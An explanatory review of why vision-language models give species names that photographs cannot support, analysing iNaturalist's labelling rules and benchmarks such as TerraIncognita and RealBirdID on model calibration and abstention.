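# Why vision-language models name a genus or species they cannot support, and how they can be made to abstain

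## Identifying an organism from a photograph, and when to stop short of species

Identifying an organism means placing it in biological classification, a system of nested groups in which every species belongs to a genus, every genus to a family, and so on upward. Naturalists traditionally worked from a specimen in the hand and a printed key. Many now start from a photograph, and software suggests a name. Some of these programs are vision-language models (VLMs), which take both images and text as input. VLMs include general chat assistants and models that researchers built for wildlife.

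Vision-language models often overcommit, meaning they give a label at a finer rank than the photograph and their own knowledge support, such as a species name when only a broader group is justified. The opposite error is to give a label that is correct but too broad to be of much use, such as "insect" for a photograph of a honeybee.

### One wasp from order to species

The British wasp *Ichneumon haemorrhoicus* belongs to the phylum Arthropoda, the class Insecta and the order Hymenoptera, which includes bees, ants and all other wasps. Its family is Ichneumonidae, slender wasps with long antennae, most of whose larvae feed on a single host insect. Its genus is *Ichneumon*, and the two-word name identifies the species. Each lower rank excludes more relatives and so needs more evidence. A blurred photograph may be enough to identify the order, but identifying the species can depend on small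 details of the body that few photographs show.

Specialists often identify ichneumonid wasps only to a level well above species. Brandon Claridge, who studied the family's classification at Utah State University, warns that the vast majority cannot be named to species from field photographs, and some not even to genus, because too many species look alike and too little is known of where and how they live. The family has over 3,300 described species in North America. Having the insect itself does not always help. Minnesota Bee Atlas' *Ichneumonidae (Ichneumonid parasitic wasps)* tells survey participants that the family name in their results means the staff could not get to genus or species. The participant still learns that a parasitic wasp was using the nest block, and that identification is very likely to be correct.

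### Three reasons to stop

A photograph may not show the feature needed to identify an organism. On NatureMapr, an Australian recording platform, one contributor explained that slender orange ichneumonids could belong to at least three genera, *Netelia*, *Enicospilus* and *Dicamptus*. Field photographs often don't show the anatomy that separates them, though a clear view of a front wing can help a lot. For birds, the missing evidence may be a call. An image is unanswerable if even an expert cannot determine the species from it.

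An identifier may also not know the group, even when the photograph shows every feature needed. An ornithologist with a sharp picture of a beetle has this problem, and so does a model shown a species that had few or no labelled images in its training data. This is true of most insect species. Warburton, Ascher and colleagues (2025), in *Community involvement in natural history*, estimate that only about 160,000 of the roughly 1 million formally described insect species have photographic records on platforms such as iNaturalist.

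Finally, the species may not have a name because no one has described it. Claridge says that most species of Ichneumoninae (the largest ichneumonid subfamily) in the western United States are undescribed. Any species name given to a wasp from one of these undescribed species is wrong, no matter how good the photograph is.

A model could in principle detect blur, a bad angle or a leaf across the wing from the image alone. It is harder to detect that a feature is missing when the photograph looks fine. If two species differ only in song, a sharp photograph of one shows no sign that anything is missing, so the model must have learned that the genus includes such a pair. *RealBirdID* (Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues, 2026), which tests when models decline to name a bird, makes the same point about images of birds that can't be identified without sound.

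The same picture can be familiar to one model and unfamiliar to another, so the only possible signal of unfamiliarity is in the model's own state, such as low confidence or the lack of a close match. An undescribed species produces the same signals as a described one that the model hasn't seen. An entomologist concludes that a wasp is undescribed by ruling out its described relatives, and a model would need dependable knowledge of all those relatives to do the same. In *TerraIncognita*, a test on rarely photographed insects, Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues (2025) therefore use "novel" to mean unseen by the model, and they acknowledge that other entomologists might be able to name many of the specimens. These signals can fail when an undescribed species closely resembles a well-photographed one, because the model may be confident and nothing in the picture shows that it is wrong.

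### How a model turns an image into a name

An encoder model, such as CLIP or its biological relative BioCLIP, chooses from a list of names that the user supplies. One part of the model converts the image into a vector, a long row of numbers, and another does the same for each name, usually set in a short phrase such as "a photo of a [species] bird". Training has brought the vectors of matching pictures and captions close together, so the similarity $s_i$ between the image and name $i$ measures how well they fit. The softmax function turns the similarities into probabilities, $p_i = e^{s_i/\tau}/\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}$, where the constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the best match stands out, and the model returns the most probable name. The probabilities always add up to 1 over the list, so the model cannot return "none of these" unless someone adds a rule for it. Lawrence and colleagues used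 a list of 3,651 bird names, and with that list even a photograph of a teapot would be identified as a bird. The user can get a probability for a genus by adding up the probabilities of its species, which for crows and ravens means adding up 53.

A generative model, such as GPT-5 or Qwen2.5-VL, writes its answer as free text. It also first converts the image into vectors, which its language model processes together with the words of the question. It then writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each according to probabilities that depend on the image, the question and what it has already written. It doesn't need a list of names to choose from, so it can write "Ichneumonidae, genus uncertain" or "unknown", but it can also write a name that no taxonomist has ever published. How often it stops short of species depends on its training and on the wording of the question.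 Its probabilities are for individual tokens, so they don't directly give the probability that the whole identification is right.

Recognition is closed-set when the true label is always on the encoder's list, and open-set when it may not be. Identifying a photograph from a rainforest light trap is an open-set problem, whether or not the model is told so. Chiranjeevi and colleagues note that the established biodiversity image collections almost exclusively test closed-set recognition, which reveals little about how a model handles species missing from its training data.

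A model abstains fully when it gives no label and partially when it stops at a rank above species, as the Minnesota staff did with their wasps. It overcommits when it claims more than it has grounds for, even if the claim happens to be right, as when it correctly guesses *Ichneumon haemorrhoicus* from a blurred orange-and-black shape.

Whether a model can stop at the right moment depends heavily on calibration, the agreement between its stated confidence and how often it is right. Of a hundred names that a well-calibrated model gives at 80% confidence, about eighty are correct. If only fifty are, the model is overconfident. According to the Biological Records Centre's *Image recognition in iRecord*, the British wildlife recording website iRecord shows users a red, amber or green score instead of the model's probability, with green starting at 70%, because training sets contain many images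 of some species and very few of others. The colours remove false precision but don't correct the model's calibration, so a wrong name given at 95% confidence still appears in green.

### How iNaturalist settles a name

Most of the datasets used to train and test these models draw on iNaturalist, where people upload observations of wild organisms and other users identify them. Users' votes determine its labels, and how the site counts those votes affects which photographs get a species name.

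According to iNaturalist's *What is the Data Quality Assessment*, an observation needs a date, a location and a photograph or sound recording, and the organism must not be captive or cultivated. It becomes "Research Grade" when more than two thirds of identifiers agree on a species or a finer label, such as a subspecies. It can also become Research Grade at a rank between family and species, such as genus, if the community agrees on that label and votes that it cannot be improved.

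The counting rule is in iNaturalist's *What are the Community Taxon and the Observation Taxon?* Each candidate group gets the score

$$\text{score} = \frac{A}{A + D + E}$$

where $A$ is the number of identifications of that group or anything inside it, $D$ the number that place the organism somewhere else entirely, and $E$ the number of broader identifications that explicitly reject the finer one. The site picks the finest group that has at least two identifications and a score above 2/3.

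If two users call a wasp *Ichneumon haemorrhoicus*, the species scores 2/2. A specialist who thinks the photograph cannot support a species name may then add "genus *Ichneumon*". Unless the specialist also marks an explicit disagreement, this identification is left out of the species' score, which stays at 2/2. If the specialist does mark the disagreement, the score falls to 2/3. A species name needs a score above 2/3, so the label changes to the genus. If three users had agreed on the species, one disagreement would lower the score only to 3/4, and the species name would remain.

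A user who works on British ichneumonids complained about this on the platform's forum, in a post titled *Community identification model doesn't work*. The user objected that setting a Research Grade record back to genus counts as support for the species name, when the identifier means that the evidence doesn't reach that far. The formula actually treats a plain genus label as neutral, and identifiers can use an explicit disagreement to say that the evidence doesn't support the species. But the user had a point, since a specialist who gives only the correct, cautious label changes nothing. The user added that on records below Research Grade, nothing stops a beginner from matching the wasp to a picture on the web and naming it. One record was labeled *Ichneumon haemorrhoicus crassigena*, a subspecies name missing from both the checklist and the latest monograph on the genus. The user thought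 most ichneumonid records on the site were wrong. This is one person's estimate rather than an audit, but it is consistent with Claridge's warning.

Labels are much more accurate than that across all organisms. iNaturalist (2024) recruited more than 2,750 experienced users to check a random sample of 10,000 observations and found that Research Grade names were correct 95% of the time on average. However, a random sample contains mostly common species, and the checkers came from the same community as the original identifiers. Accuracy also varied by group, and was 81% for common European fungi (confidence interval 68% to 91%).

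For machine learning, the photographs that never reach Research Grade may matter more than the wrong labels. Warburton and colleagues found that 58% of insect observations were Research Grade at the end of 2024, which left over 25 million without an agreed name. Many of these haven't been reviewed, but they also include the hard cases. Lawrence and colleagues note that earlier bird datasets built from iNaturalist used only Research Grade images, mostly with a species label. Models built on such datasets are therefore trained and tested mainly on photographs that somebody managed to name.

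### What a wrong name costs

Suitably licensed Research Grade observations pass from iNaturalist to the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), a database of over 3 billion records that ecologists use to map where species live. A wrong name is then hard to remove, because a plausible but wrong species is harder for automated checks to detect than a date in the wrong century or a location at sea. *Influence of different data cleaning solutions of point‐occurrence records* compared automated cleaning of GBIF data with cleaning by experts, and none of the automated methods caught misidentified specimens.

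Errors can also spread from the model to the data. iNaturalist's image model learns from users' observations and suggests names to users, who often start from its suggestion. Warburton and colleagues report, from discussion among identifiers, that people are still working to correct the model's mistakes before repetition embeds them in the data. The model has also helped a great deal. Across all groups, the time for an observation to reach Research Grade fell from a year in 2011 to four hours in 2021. Museum specimens can be mislabelled too. *BOLD and GenBank revisited* cites an earlier check of one genus of robber flies in museum collections, which found that 12% of the species identifications were wrong, although museums keep the specimens, so someone can re-examine them.

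Misidentifying a mushroom can be fatal. The French food safety agency ANSES counted 1,363 people who contacted poison centres with symptoms after eating mushrooms in the second half of 2024, three of whom died (*Mushroom picking*, 2025). The most serious confusions often involved the death cap, which people mistake for the edible parasol mushroom. The two belong to different families in the order Agaricales, so an app that named only the order would have given nobody a reason to eat the mushroom. ANSES does not say how many of the 1,363 had used an app, but Service-Public's *Mushroom picking* (2026), a French government notice, reports that poison centres have since traced some confusions to recognition apps that gave wrong names.

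People's Daily Health, a Chinese news service, reported in *一家三口AI识菇中毒，4岁女童进PICU，专家：不采、不买、不吃野生蘑菇* (2026) that a family of three in Wuhan picked wild mushrooms, photographed them and checked them with an AI tool, which gave no warning of poison. All three fell ill, and one child went into intensive care with liver enzymes that peaked at more than 100 times the normal level. The child survived. The parents had years of picking experience and used the tool as a second check, so the lack of a warning probably influenced their decision to eat the mushrooms. The news service did not identify the tool or say what name, if any, it gave. The case is therefore clearer evidence of the danger of false reassurance than of a wrong species name.

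## What models do with insects they have hardly seen

Many of the moths that fly to lamps in the Amazon have almost no labelled photographs online, and some have no scientific name. Chiranjeevi and colleagues built the TerraIncognita benchmark around insects like these. They gave twelve vision-language models photographs of familiar and unfamiliar species and told them to write "Unknown" at any taxonomic rank where they were not confident. If a model's confidence reflects how accurately it can identify an insect, it should name a species much less often for the unfamiliar ones.

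### Two sets of photographs and one prompt

The known set has 200 photographs of 100 species, all from Research Grade observations on iNaturalist. The researchers chose clear pictures with visible anatomy and matched the orders and families to those in the other set. Every photograph is labelled with its order, family, genus and species, the four ranks the benchmark uses.

The novel set consists of 237 photographs of 100 species that are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. The field entomologist Harold Greeney and his team photographed them in Ecuador, northern Brazil and Panama, using a lamp in front of a white sheet to attract nocturnal insects. After an expert examined the specimens, the team ran the photographs through commercial image-classification software and flagged an insect as potentially novel if no existing species matched. Most labels stop at order or family,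 and only 12 of the 100 species have a species label. The set includes 61 species of moths and butterflies, 21 of them from the moth family Crambidae, and 18 species of beetles.

The novel set is harder than a random night's catch because the software check removed insects that existing image classifiers could already match. Photographs in the known set were included only if they showed clear anatomy, while a substantial number of the novel ones were taken in the field with a smartphone. Some of the difference between a model's results on the two sets may therefore come from the photographs rather than from how familiar the insects are.

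All twelve models got the same prompt. It described the model as an entomologist, listed the four ranks, and included instructions to fill in each rank it was confident about and write "Unknown" for the rest. The prompt gave no worked examples and no location, so the only clue that a moth came from Ecuador was the moth's appearance.

### How often the models named a species

The benchmark's main score is discovery accuracy. On a known insect, a model earns the point by giving a species name. On a novel insect, it earns the point by writing "Unknown" at the species rank, or at a higher rank if the expert's label stops earlier. Four of the twelve models show how far apart the results were:

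| Model | Discovery accuracy, known insects | Discovery accuracy, novel insects | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61.0% | 55.3% | 73.3 |
| o3 | 31.5% | 80.2% | 73.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.0% | 58.7% | 66.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | 87.8% | 64.5 |

Claude 3 Opus never named a species for a known insect, and it tied for the highest score on novel insects. GPT-4.1 named species more readily than any other model and scored lowest on novel insects. Chiranjeevi and colleagues conclude that models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash commit too early on novel insects, while most models are too cautious with known ones.

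The combined score does not show this contrast. GPT-4.1 and o3 tie because each earned 253 of the 437 available points, although GPT-4.1 earned 122 of them on known insects and o3 only 63. Every model's combined score equals $2a/(1+a)$, where $a$ is its share of all the points, so the score adds no information beyond the total. Claude 3 Opus named no known species, yet it scored within ten points of the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (73.7).

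It is more useful to compare how often a model names a species on each set. The paper does not give that rate for the novel insects, but its totals allow an estimate. Claude 3 Opus, Grok-2-Vision and Llama 4 Maverick named a species on 0%, 1% and 5% of the known photographs, and all three scored 87.76% on the novel set, which is 208 of 237. Models that hardly ever name a species should be right on nearly every photograph where "Unknown" is the correct answer, so the 29 they all missed are probably photographs where it counts as wrong. Twelve of the novel species have a species label, and at the set's average of 2.37 photographs per species, they would supply about 28 photographs, close to the 29 missed.

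Suppose, then, that "Unknown" is the right answer on 208 novel photographs and the wrong one on 29. GPT-4.1 earned 131 points on the novel set. If it earned $m$ of those by naming a species on the 29, it earned the other $131 - m$ by abstaining on the 208. It must then have named a species on

$$208 - (131 - m) = 77 + m$$

of the 208. Since $m$ lies between 0 and 29, the answer lies between 77 and 106 photographs, or 37% to 51%. If GPT-4.1 named species equally often in both groups, the rate is 43%. The same calculation for other models, again derived from the totals rather than published in the paper, gives these rates:

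| Model | Names a species, known insects | Names a species, novel insects (possible range) | Novel insects, if the rate is the same in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61% | 37–51% | 43% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47% | 23–37% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 33–47% | 39% |
| o3 | 31.5% | 9–23% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 16.5% | 12–25% | 13% |
| Qwen2-VL | 16% | 14–28% | 16% |

Familiarity made a large difference to o3, which probably named a species about a third as often for novel insects as for familiar ones. It made some difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, and perhaps none to Gemini 2.5 Flash or Qwen2-VL. Each set had about 200 photographs, often including several of the same insect, so a gap of a few points could easily be chance. Even so, GPT-4.1 named a species for more than a third of the insects it should have left unnamed under the benchmark's rules.

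These estimates depend on the guess about the 29 photographs, and the labels of the individual images could confirm or refute that guess. The definition of discovery accuracy is also not entirely clear about what counts as a failure. If a model loses the point for naming a genus when the expert's label stops at family, the novel rates include genus guesses as well as species names. The true species rates would then be lower, and the models more sensitive to familiarity, than the table suggests.

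On the same assumption, a program that wrote a species name for every photograph without processing the image would get a combined score of 68.8, which is higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's score.

### How often the names were right

Such a program could do well because discovery accuracy gives the point for any species name on a known insect, right or wrong. Chiranjeevi and colleagues measure correctness separately, with an F1 score at each rank. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of the names given that are right, with recall $R$, the share of insects that get the right name:

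$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Wrong names lower precision, while abstentions lower only recall. The scores below are percentages. The novel set has scores only for order and family because few of its labels are more specific.

| Model | Order, known | Family, known | Genus, known | Species, known | Order, novel | Family, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 44.3 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 49.5 | 16.7 |
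| o3 | 100 | 44.2 | 13.7 | 1.4 | 53.0 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.8 | 38.6 | 7.8 | 3.0 | 41.6 | 15.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 52.8 | 26.1 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 24.1 | 3.8 |

GPT-4.1 and Claude 3 Opus both scored 0.0 for species on the known insects, but GPT-4.1 offered 122 species names, none of which was scored as correct, while Claude 3 Opus offered no species names. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest species score of any model, at 3.0. The paper's abstract puts the top models below 2%, which does not match the paper's own results.

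A zero from 122 attempts suggests a problem with how the scorer matched names. The dataset stores only the second half of a species name, so *Acronicta cyanescens* appears as "cyanescens". A model that wrote the full name in the species field might fail an exact match even when it was right. This could explain the zero, but most of the 122 names were still wrong, because GPT-4.1 had to get the genus right to get the species right, and its genus score was only 8.0.

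GPT-4.1 can identify some insects, despite the zero. In *MIRAGE* (2025), a benchmark based on people's questions to agricultural experts, it correctly identified 33% to 35% of the insects and pests, depending on which of three language models judged the answers. Insects that people ask about are probably more common and better photographed than the moths in TerraIncognita, and a language-model judge can accept a correct answer in more than one form.

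With a best species F1 of only 3.0, a model that writes "Unknown" for the species of a known insect has usually made the right choice. Chiranjeevi and colleagues attribute these abstentions to a "conservative bias", since iNaturalist has public photographs of all these species, but a model may still be unable to recognise a species that has been photographed. The results for order are stronger evidence of excessive caution. GPT-4.1 and o3 placed the known insects in their orders perfectly, so the photographs showed enough for that. Claude 3 Opus scored only 52.8 on the same photographs. Its score could reflect either abstentions or wrong orders, but Chiranjeevi and colleagues describe the Claude models as abstaining more aggressively than most.

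On the novel insects, even the models' order and family answers were unreliable. GPT-4.1's order score fell from 100 to 49.5, although both sets cover eight orders and a beetle from an unfamiliar species still has a beetle's hard wing cases. Part of the fall may come from averaging, because if every order counts equally, a few mistakes on the rarest ones would lower the score sharply. Averaging is less likely to explain the family scores, since no model got above 17. A model that gives only the family is therefore still likely to be wrong on many of these insects, and for some the only safe answer would be the order.

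### What the models gave as their reasons

A second version of the prompt also asked the model to justify its labels in 50 to 60 words. Entomologists then reviewed the answers for about 20 photographs. The researchers had picked difficult photographs for which the model gave a more specific label than the expert was sure of, so the review provides examples of overcommitment but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

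A model identified the moth in one photograph as *Rivula propinqualis*. It got the order and the family, Erebidae, right. For the genus, it cited the moth's straw-yellow colour, its resting posture and faint stripes on its forewings. The moth did have these features, but so do moths in many unrelated genera. The researchers call this error "misguided justification". The expert at first found the name plausible, then noticed that the wing spots were in slightly the wrong places and that tropical members of *Rivula* have quite different patterns. *R. propinqualis* also lives more than 1,000 kilometres to the north, and the moth may belong to an undescribed species. The prompt gave no location, so the model couldn't have used the range, but it could have used the spots.

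The model named a second moth *Ponometia candefacta*. It again got the order and family right, but cited a coiled tongue and tympanal organs (a moth's ears) as evidence. Both are textbook features of moths, but neither was visible in the photograph. The researchers call this "morphological hallucination". The model based the genus on the moth's supposed mimicry of a bird dropping, which the expert said the image couldn't establish. The researchers call this "speculative inference", meaning reasoning from behaviour, ecology or life cycle that no photograph could show. The expert saw no match with the species and suggested the genus *Elaphria* or something undescribed.

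With the third moth, the model went wrong earlier, at the family level. It chose Pyralidae based on the narrow forewings and snout-like palps (feelers beside the mouth), although many families share both features. The review classes this partly as "style over substance", meaning that the model went by pose, outline or general impression. Within the wrong family, it then chose the genus *Achroia* and the common species *Achroia grisella*. The expert found no resemblance to that species in shape, posture or pattern.

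The researchers call all three species names "taxonomic overreach", another term for overcommitment. A cautious identifier would have stopped at the rank the evidence supported, which was family for the first two moths and order for the third.

The best answer in the published examples concerns a true bug of the family Coreidae. The model justified the order by the piercing mouthparts and forewing structure, and the family by the narrow abdomen and the flattened expansions on the hind legs. The expert agreed with both. At the species rank the model wrote "Unknown" and explained that the markings were indistinct and the variation subtle, which the researchers count as a correct abstention. But it should have stopped at the family, because the expert thought the genus it named, *Leptoglossus*, was wrong. One of the model's reasons for choosing that genus was that the wings had no zigzag pattern,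 which the expert took as evidence against *Leptoglossus*.

The explanations are weaker evidence about why the models chose these names. The prompt asked for each label before its explanation, so the written reasons could not have led to the label, although a model such as o3 also reasons before it answers. The required length may also have encouraged padding. Scaled wings are enough to show that an insect is a moth or butterfly, but a model that has to write another forty words may well add a coiled tongue. The failure types are therefore best read as describing flaws in the explanations, which would matter to anyone who trusts a name because the reasons sound expert.

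### Newer models on little-photographed species

Chiranjeevi and colleagues planned to replace about a quarter of the photographs every three months and to track new models. Their project page shows no results from a later release, and all twelve models in the original results are now old. Later tests have used newer models on other organisms, but they required a species name or gave no credit for withholding one. They show how good the names are when a model has to give one, but can't show how often a model would choose to name a species.

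*AgriTaxon* covers 7,432 kinds of crops, livestock, pests and weeds, and tests fourteen models released up to February 2026. When the models had to name a pest without options, Gemini 3 Pro was right 30.0% of the time and GPT-5 17.2%, while the best model, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, reached 39.6%. When they chose between the right name and three similar ones, Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.5% and GPT-5 68.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Models can thus often pick the right name from a list when they can't produce it themselves.

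Annotators also reviewed 75 of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers across all four domains. In 63% of them, the model had confused related organisms. For example, it named the pasture legume *Stylosanthes capitata* as *Stylosanthes humilis*, when "*Stylosanthes*, species uncertain" would have been correct. In 13% the name was unrelated to the true one, and in only 9% did the model give no name at all, typically for obscure species. The benchmark gives credit only for a correct name, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the model would abstain if it could do so without losing credit. Small models sometimes invent names. In *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026), 5.9% to 9.6% of free-text answers were species that do not exist.

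The largest test of the link between accuracy and familiarity used vertebrates. In *Is conservation AI ready?*, Paez Salamanca (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 10,000 Research Grade photographs from iNaturalist, with 2,000 each of amphibians, birds, fishes, mammals and reptiles, covering 1,690 species that occur in Colombia. The prompt said that the animal had been seen in Colombia and required a family, genus and species for every photograph, with low or medium confidence if the model was unsure. Because OpenAI does not disclose what the model trained on, Paez Salamanca used the number of Research Grade photographic records of each species worldwide as a proxy for familiarity.

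GPT-5.2 named the right species in 948 cases, or 9.5%. Its accuracy ranged from 2.6% for amphibians to 18.9% for reptiles. It did better on species with more records in every group except amphibians, where the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance. For mammals, an increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the record count was associated with nearly three times the odds of a correct name. Claude and Gemini models showed broadly the same pattern on the same images.

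The direction of the study's trend is more believable than its specific estimates for poorly recorded species. Paez Salamanca reports a fitted accuracy of 22.3% across all groups at a record count that 90% of the species exceed. If accuracy rises with the number of records, accuracy for most species should be higher than that, yet the overall accuracy was 9.5%. The fitted curves give more weight to answers with higher stated confidence, but this weighting could raise the overall figure to 12% at most, so it can't fully explain the gap.

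In the typical fish family, the model gave about 19% of the misidentified photographs the name of an animal that wasn't a fish. Paez Salamanca treats these as severe errors by the model, but a few of the photographs may show two animals, such as a heron with its catch, and mislabeled photographs would produce the same result.

Recently described species were also harder, at least among mammals and reptiles. When taxonomists split one species into several, existing photographs and web pages keep the old name, and a model that learned from them will probably repeat it. ChatGPT, for example, gave the old name for *Coendou vossi*, a porcupine from northern Colombia that taxonomists separated from a group of similar porcupines in 2025. This kind of unfamiliarity is difficult to detect by checking for close matches, because the model may have seen plenty of photographs of the animal under its old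 name.

Telling the model where a photograph was taken doesn't reliably prevent mistakes like the one it made with *Rivula*. When the prompt specified that a camera-trap photograph of a small mammal came from Colombia, ChatGPT still suggested *Bassariscus sumichrasti*, a raccoon relative whose range runs from southern Mexico to Panama.

GPT-5.2 expressed some doubt about its forced answers, marking only 1.5% as high confidence and 14.9% as low. It marked the remaining 83.6% as medium, but at most about 11% of those were correct, because it gave only 948 correct names in total.

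## What models do when the photograph hides the deciding feature

American crows and fish crows look almost identical, and birders usually tell them apart by voice. Even a model trained on thousands of photographs of both may have no way to tell which species a new photograph shows, so it can only give the genus, *Corvus*. RealBirdID, which Lawrence and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, tests whether models stop at the genus in such cases. Many of the birds in RealBirdID that can't be identified to species belong to common genera such as crows, gulls and ducks, whereas Chiranjeevi and colleagues chose insects that the models had hardly seen.

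### Building the two sets of photographs

Lawrence and colleagues started from 1.4 million bird observations on iNaturalist, including ones that never reached Research Grade. They kept the first photograph of each and used software to discard pictures without a bird or of very poor technical quality, which left 410,000. They then kept only observations with at least two contributors and at least one genus-level identification, and removed photographs of dead birds, eggs and loose feathers.

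Next, a program searched the comments and identification histories for remarks that explained the doubt. It kept 5,300 observations where the community got no further than genus and somebody gave a usable reason. An expert checked some of them with a field identification tool, and the researchers used the corrections to refine the search. The final unanswerable set has 3,253 photographs with three possible reasons: the identifier needs to hear the bird, the angle or an obstruction hides a feature, or the image quality is too low.

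For the answerable set, the researchers listed every species in the same genera and collected up to 200 Research Grade photographs of each. This produced 31,885 photographs of 3,442 species in 248 genera, about nine per species.

### Three scores and what they showed

The most important score measures how well a model's confidence separates the unanswerable photographs from the answerable ones. The researchers take the probability of the model's top species as its confidence and withhold the name when that falls below a threshold. An ideal model would withhold every name on the unanswerable set and none on the answerable one. The researchers vary the threshold and plot the share of names withheld in the unanswerable set against the share withheld in the answerable set. The area under that curve is the chance, in percent, that a random unanswerable photograph gets lower confidence than a random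 answerable one. Guessing scores 50, and a model scores below 50 if it tends to be more confident about the unanswerable photographs.

A second score measures classification. As the threshold rises, the model names a genus instead of a species, and then broader groups, so its answers become more accurate but less specific. The score is the area under that trade-off curve. The third score averages the model's accuracy as it withholds more and more of its least confident answers.

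| Model | Species correct, answerable | Genus correct, answerable | Genus correct, unanswerable | Classification score | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP | 17.0% | 57.0% | 57.6% | 68.9 | 49.6 |
| SigLIP | 3.7% | 36.7% | 40.0% | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5 | 10.4% | 45.6% | 58.6% | 57.7 | 44.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7% | 52.8% | 60.1% | 56.4 | 46.2 |

(The paper's text credits the 57.7 to Gemini, but its detailed results list it under GPT-5.)

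Separation ranged from 39.2 to 53.2 across the sixteen models in the main comparison. Only SigLIP, a general-purpose encoder model, scored above 50, and it had the lowest species accuracy of any encoder. Other confidence measures, such as the top name's lead over the second, gave similar results. Stopping at genus would not have been safe either, because GPT-5 and Gemini got the genus wrong on about 40% of the unanswerable photographs.

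The models' confidence still helped to predict whether a name was right, even though it didn't indicate whether the photograph could support a name. GPT-5 named 10.4% of the answerable birds correctly when it had to answer every time, but its accuracy averaged 21.5% as the researchers withheld more and more of its least confident answers.

For generative models, the researchers calculated confidence from the model's written answer, using a method from *You May Speak Freely* (Lawrence, Saha and colleagues, 2025). The model first answers a question about the photograph in its own words. A second step then uses only the text of that answer to calculate how probable each name on the species list is. If the answer is just "American crow", the second step will give that name a high probability, however uncertain the model was when it wrote it. The separation score for GPT-5 therefore reflects how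 definitely its written answers name one species, and those answers are all a user would see. Both GPT-5 and Gemini ran at their lowest reasoning setting, and newer models have since replaced them.

The best classifier, BioCLIP-2, got 41% of species and 76% of genera right, but the researchers left it out of the main comparison. Its training data included 56.5% of the answerable photographs and only 1.1% of the unanswerable ones. It could appear to separate the two sets well only because it is more confident about photographs from its training data.

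### Common birds may distort the separation score

All sixteen models identified the genus more accurately on the unanswerable set than on the answerable one. This is odd if the main difference between the sets is that one lacks evidence. In *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?*, which compared clear photographs with camera-trap images of the same 96 species, the blur, darkness and partial views lowered accuracy at the species, genus and family levels. BioCLIP's species accuracy fell from 89% to 71%.

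The likely explanation is that the two sets contain the same genera in very different proportions. Crows and ravens make up 12.6% of the unanswerable photographs in Lawrence and colleagues' genus counts, but only 1.5% of the answerable species (53 of 3,442). The white-eyes, a genus of small songbirds, have 111 species but only one unanswerable photograph. Models have seen far more crows than white-eyes, so they may be more confident about a bad photograph of a crow than a good one of a white-eye.

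A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model's confidence is 70% for answerable photographs of crows and 60% for unanswerable ones, while for white-eyes it is 10% and 5%. Within each genus, the model separates answerable from unanswerable photographs perfectly. But if crows make up 90% of the unanswerable set and white-eyes 90% of the answerable set, most comparisons are between an unanswerable crow at 60% and an answerable white-eye at 10%, so the model's separation score would be 19.

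The published results fit this explanation. Of the sixteen models, those with a larger advantage in genus accuracy on the unanswerable set tended to have lower separation, with a correlation of about −0.7 (calculated here from the published scores). The advantage was 13 points for GPT-5 and 18 for InternVL3, a smaller generative model. The scores below 50 are therefore weak evidence that models are more confident when the deciding feature is missing. Comparing photographs of crows only with other photographs of crows would settle the question, but the published scores pool all the genera.

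BioCLIP is better evidence that the failure is real. Its genus accuracy was almost the same on both sets, and its separation was still 49.6. This isn't conclusive, since easier genera and worse photographs could have cancelled each other out, but nothing in BioCLIP's results suggests a hidden ability to recognise unanswerable photographs.

### Adding range maps

Birders routinely use location, so Lawrence and colleagues also gave each model a shorter list of names. They used SINR, a model that estimates which species occur at given coordinates, to remove species unlikely to live where the photograph was taken. The mean classification score rose from 57.2 to 88.1, while mean separation rose only from 45.8 to 47.7.

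Much of the gain in classification probably comes from the shortened lists revealing the genus. The lists had between 1 and 34 names, and with them the encoder models got the genus right every time. No place has birds of only one genus, so the lists must have consisted largely of relatives of the bird in the picture. BioCLIP, the specialist model, also lost its advantage with these lists, scoring 86.7 against 88.7 for the smallest version of CLIP. A birder's real local list includes many genera and would help less.

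Mean separation changed little overall because it rose for all ten encoder models, from an average of 47.3 to 53.4, but fell for all six generative models, from 43.3 to 37.6.

| Model | Separation without range map | Separation with range map |
|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP | 49.6 | 54.2 |
| SigLIP | 53.2 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 44.1 | 37.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.2 | 39.3 |

For the encoders, this is a partial check on the problem with common genera. When the list contains only one genus, a model can't lose confidence by splitting it between genera, yet the encoders still did barely better than chance. The check is only partial because the number of candidates varies, and a list with one name forces the confidence to 100%.

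The fall for generative models is harder to explain. The shorter list may have come in only at the second step, after the model had written its answer. For a rare bird from the answerable set, that answer would often name a species not on the local list and so get low confidence at the second step. For a common crow or gull, the answer would more often match a local species and get high confidence. If so, the fall again comes from the mix of birds and is only weak evidence that location makes these models worse at abstaining.

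### Does disagreement prove that a photograph is unanswerable?

An iNaturalist observation can stop at genus because the right expert never looked at it, or because someone corrected a beginner's wrong name. Requiring a stated reason rules out some of these cases. But a keyword search can also pick up a doubt that another user later resolved, and the expert reviewed only some of the photographs. Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge that experts may disagree about what counts as an obstructed view. In the benchmark's favour, the iNaturalist users who couldn't name the bird could see every photograph in the observation as well as its date and location, so a model that sees only the first photograph has even less evidence.

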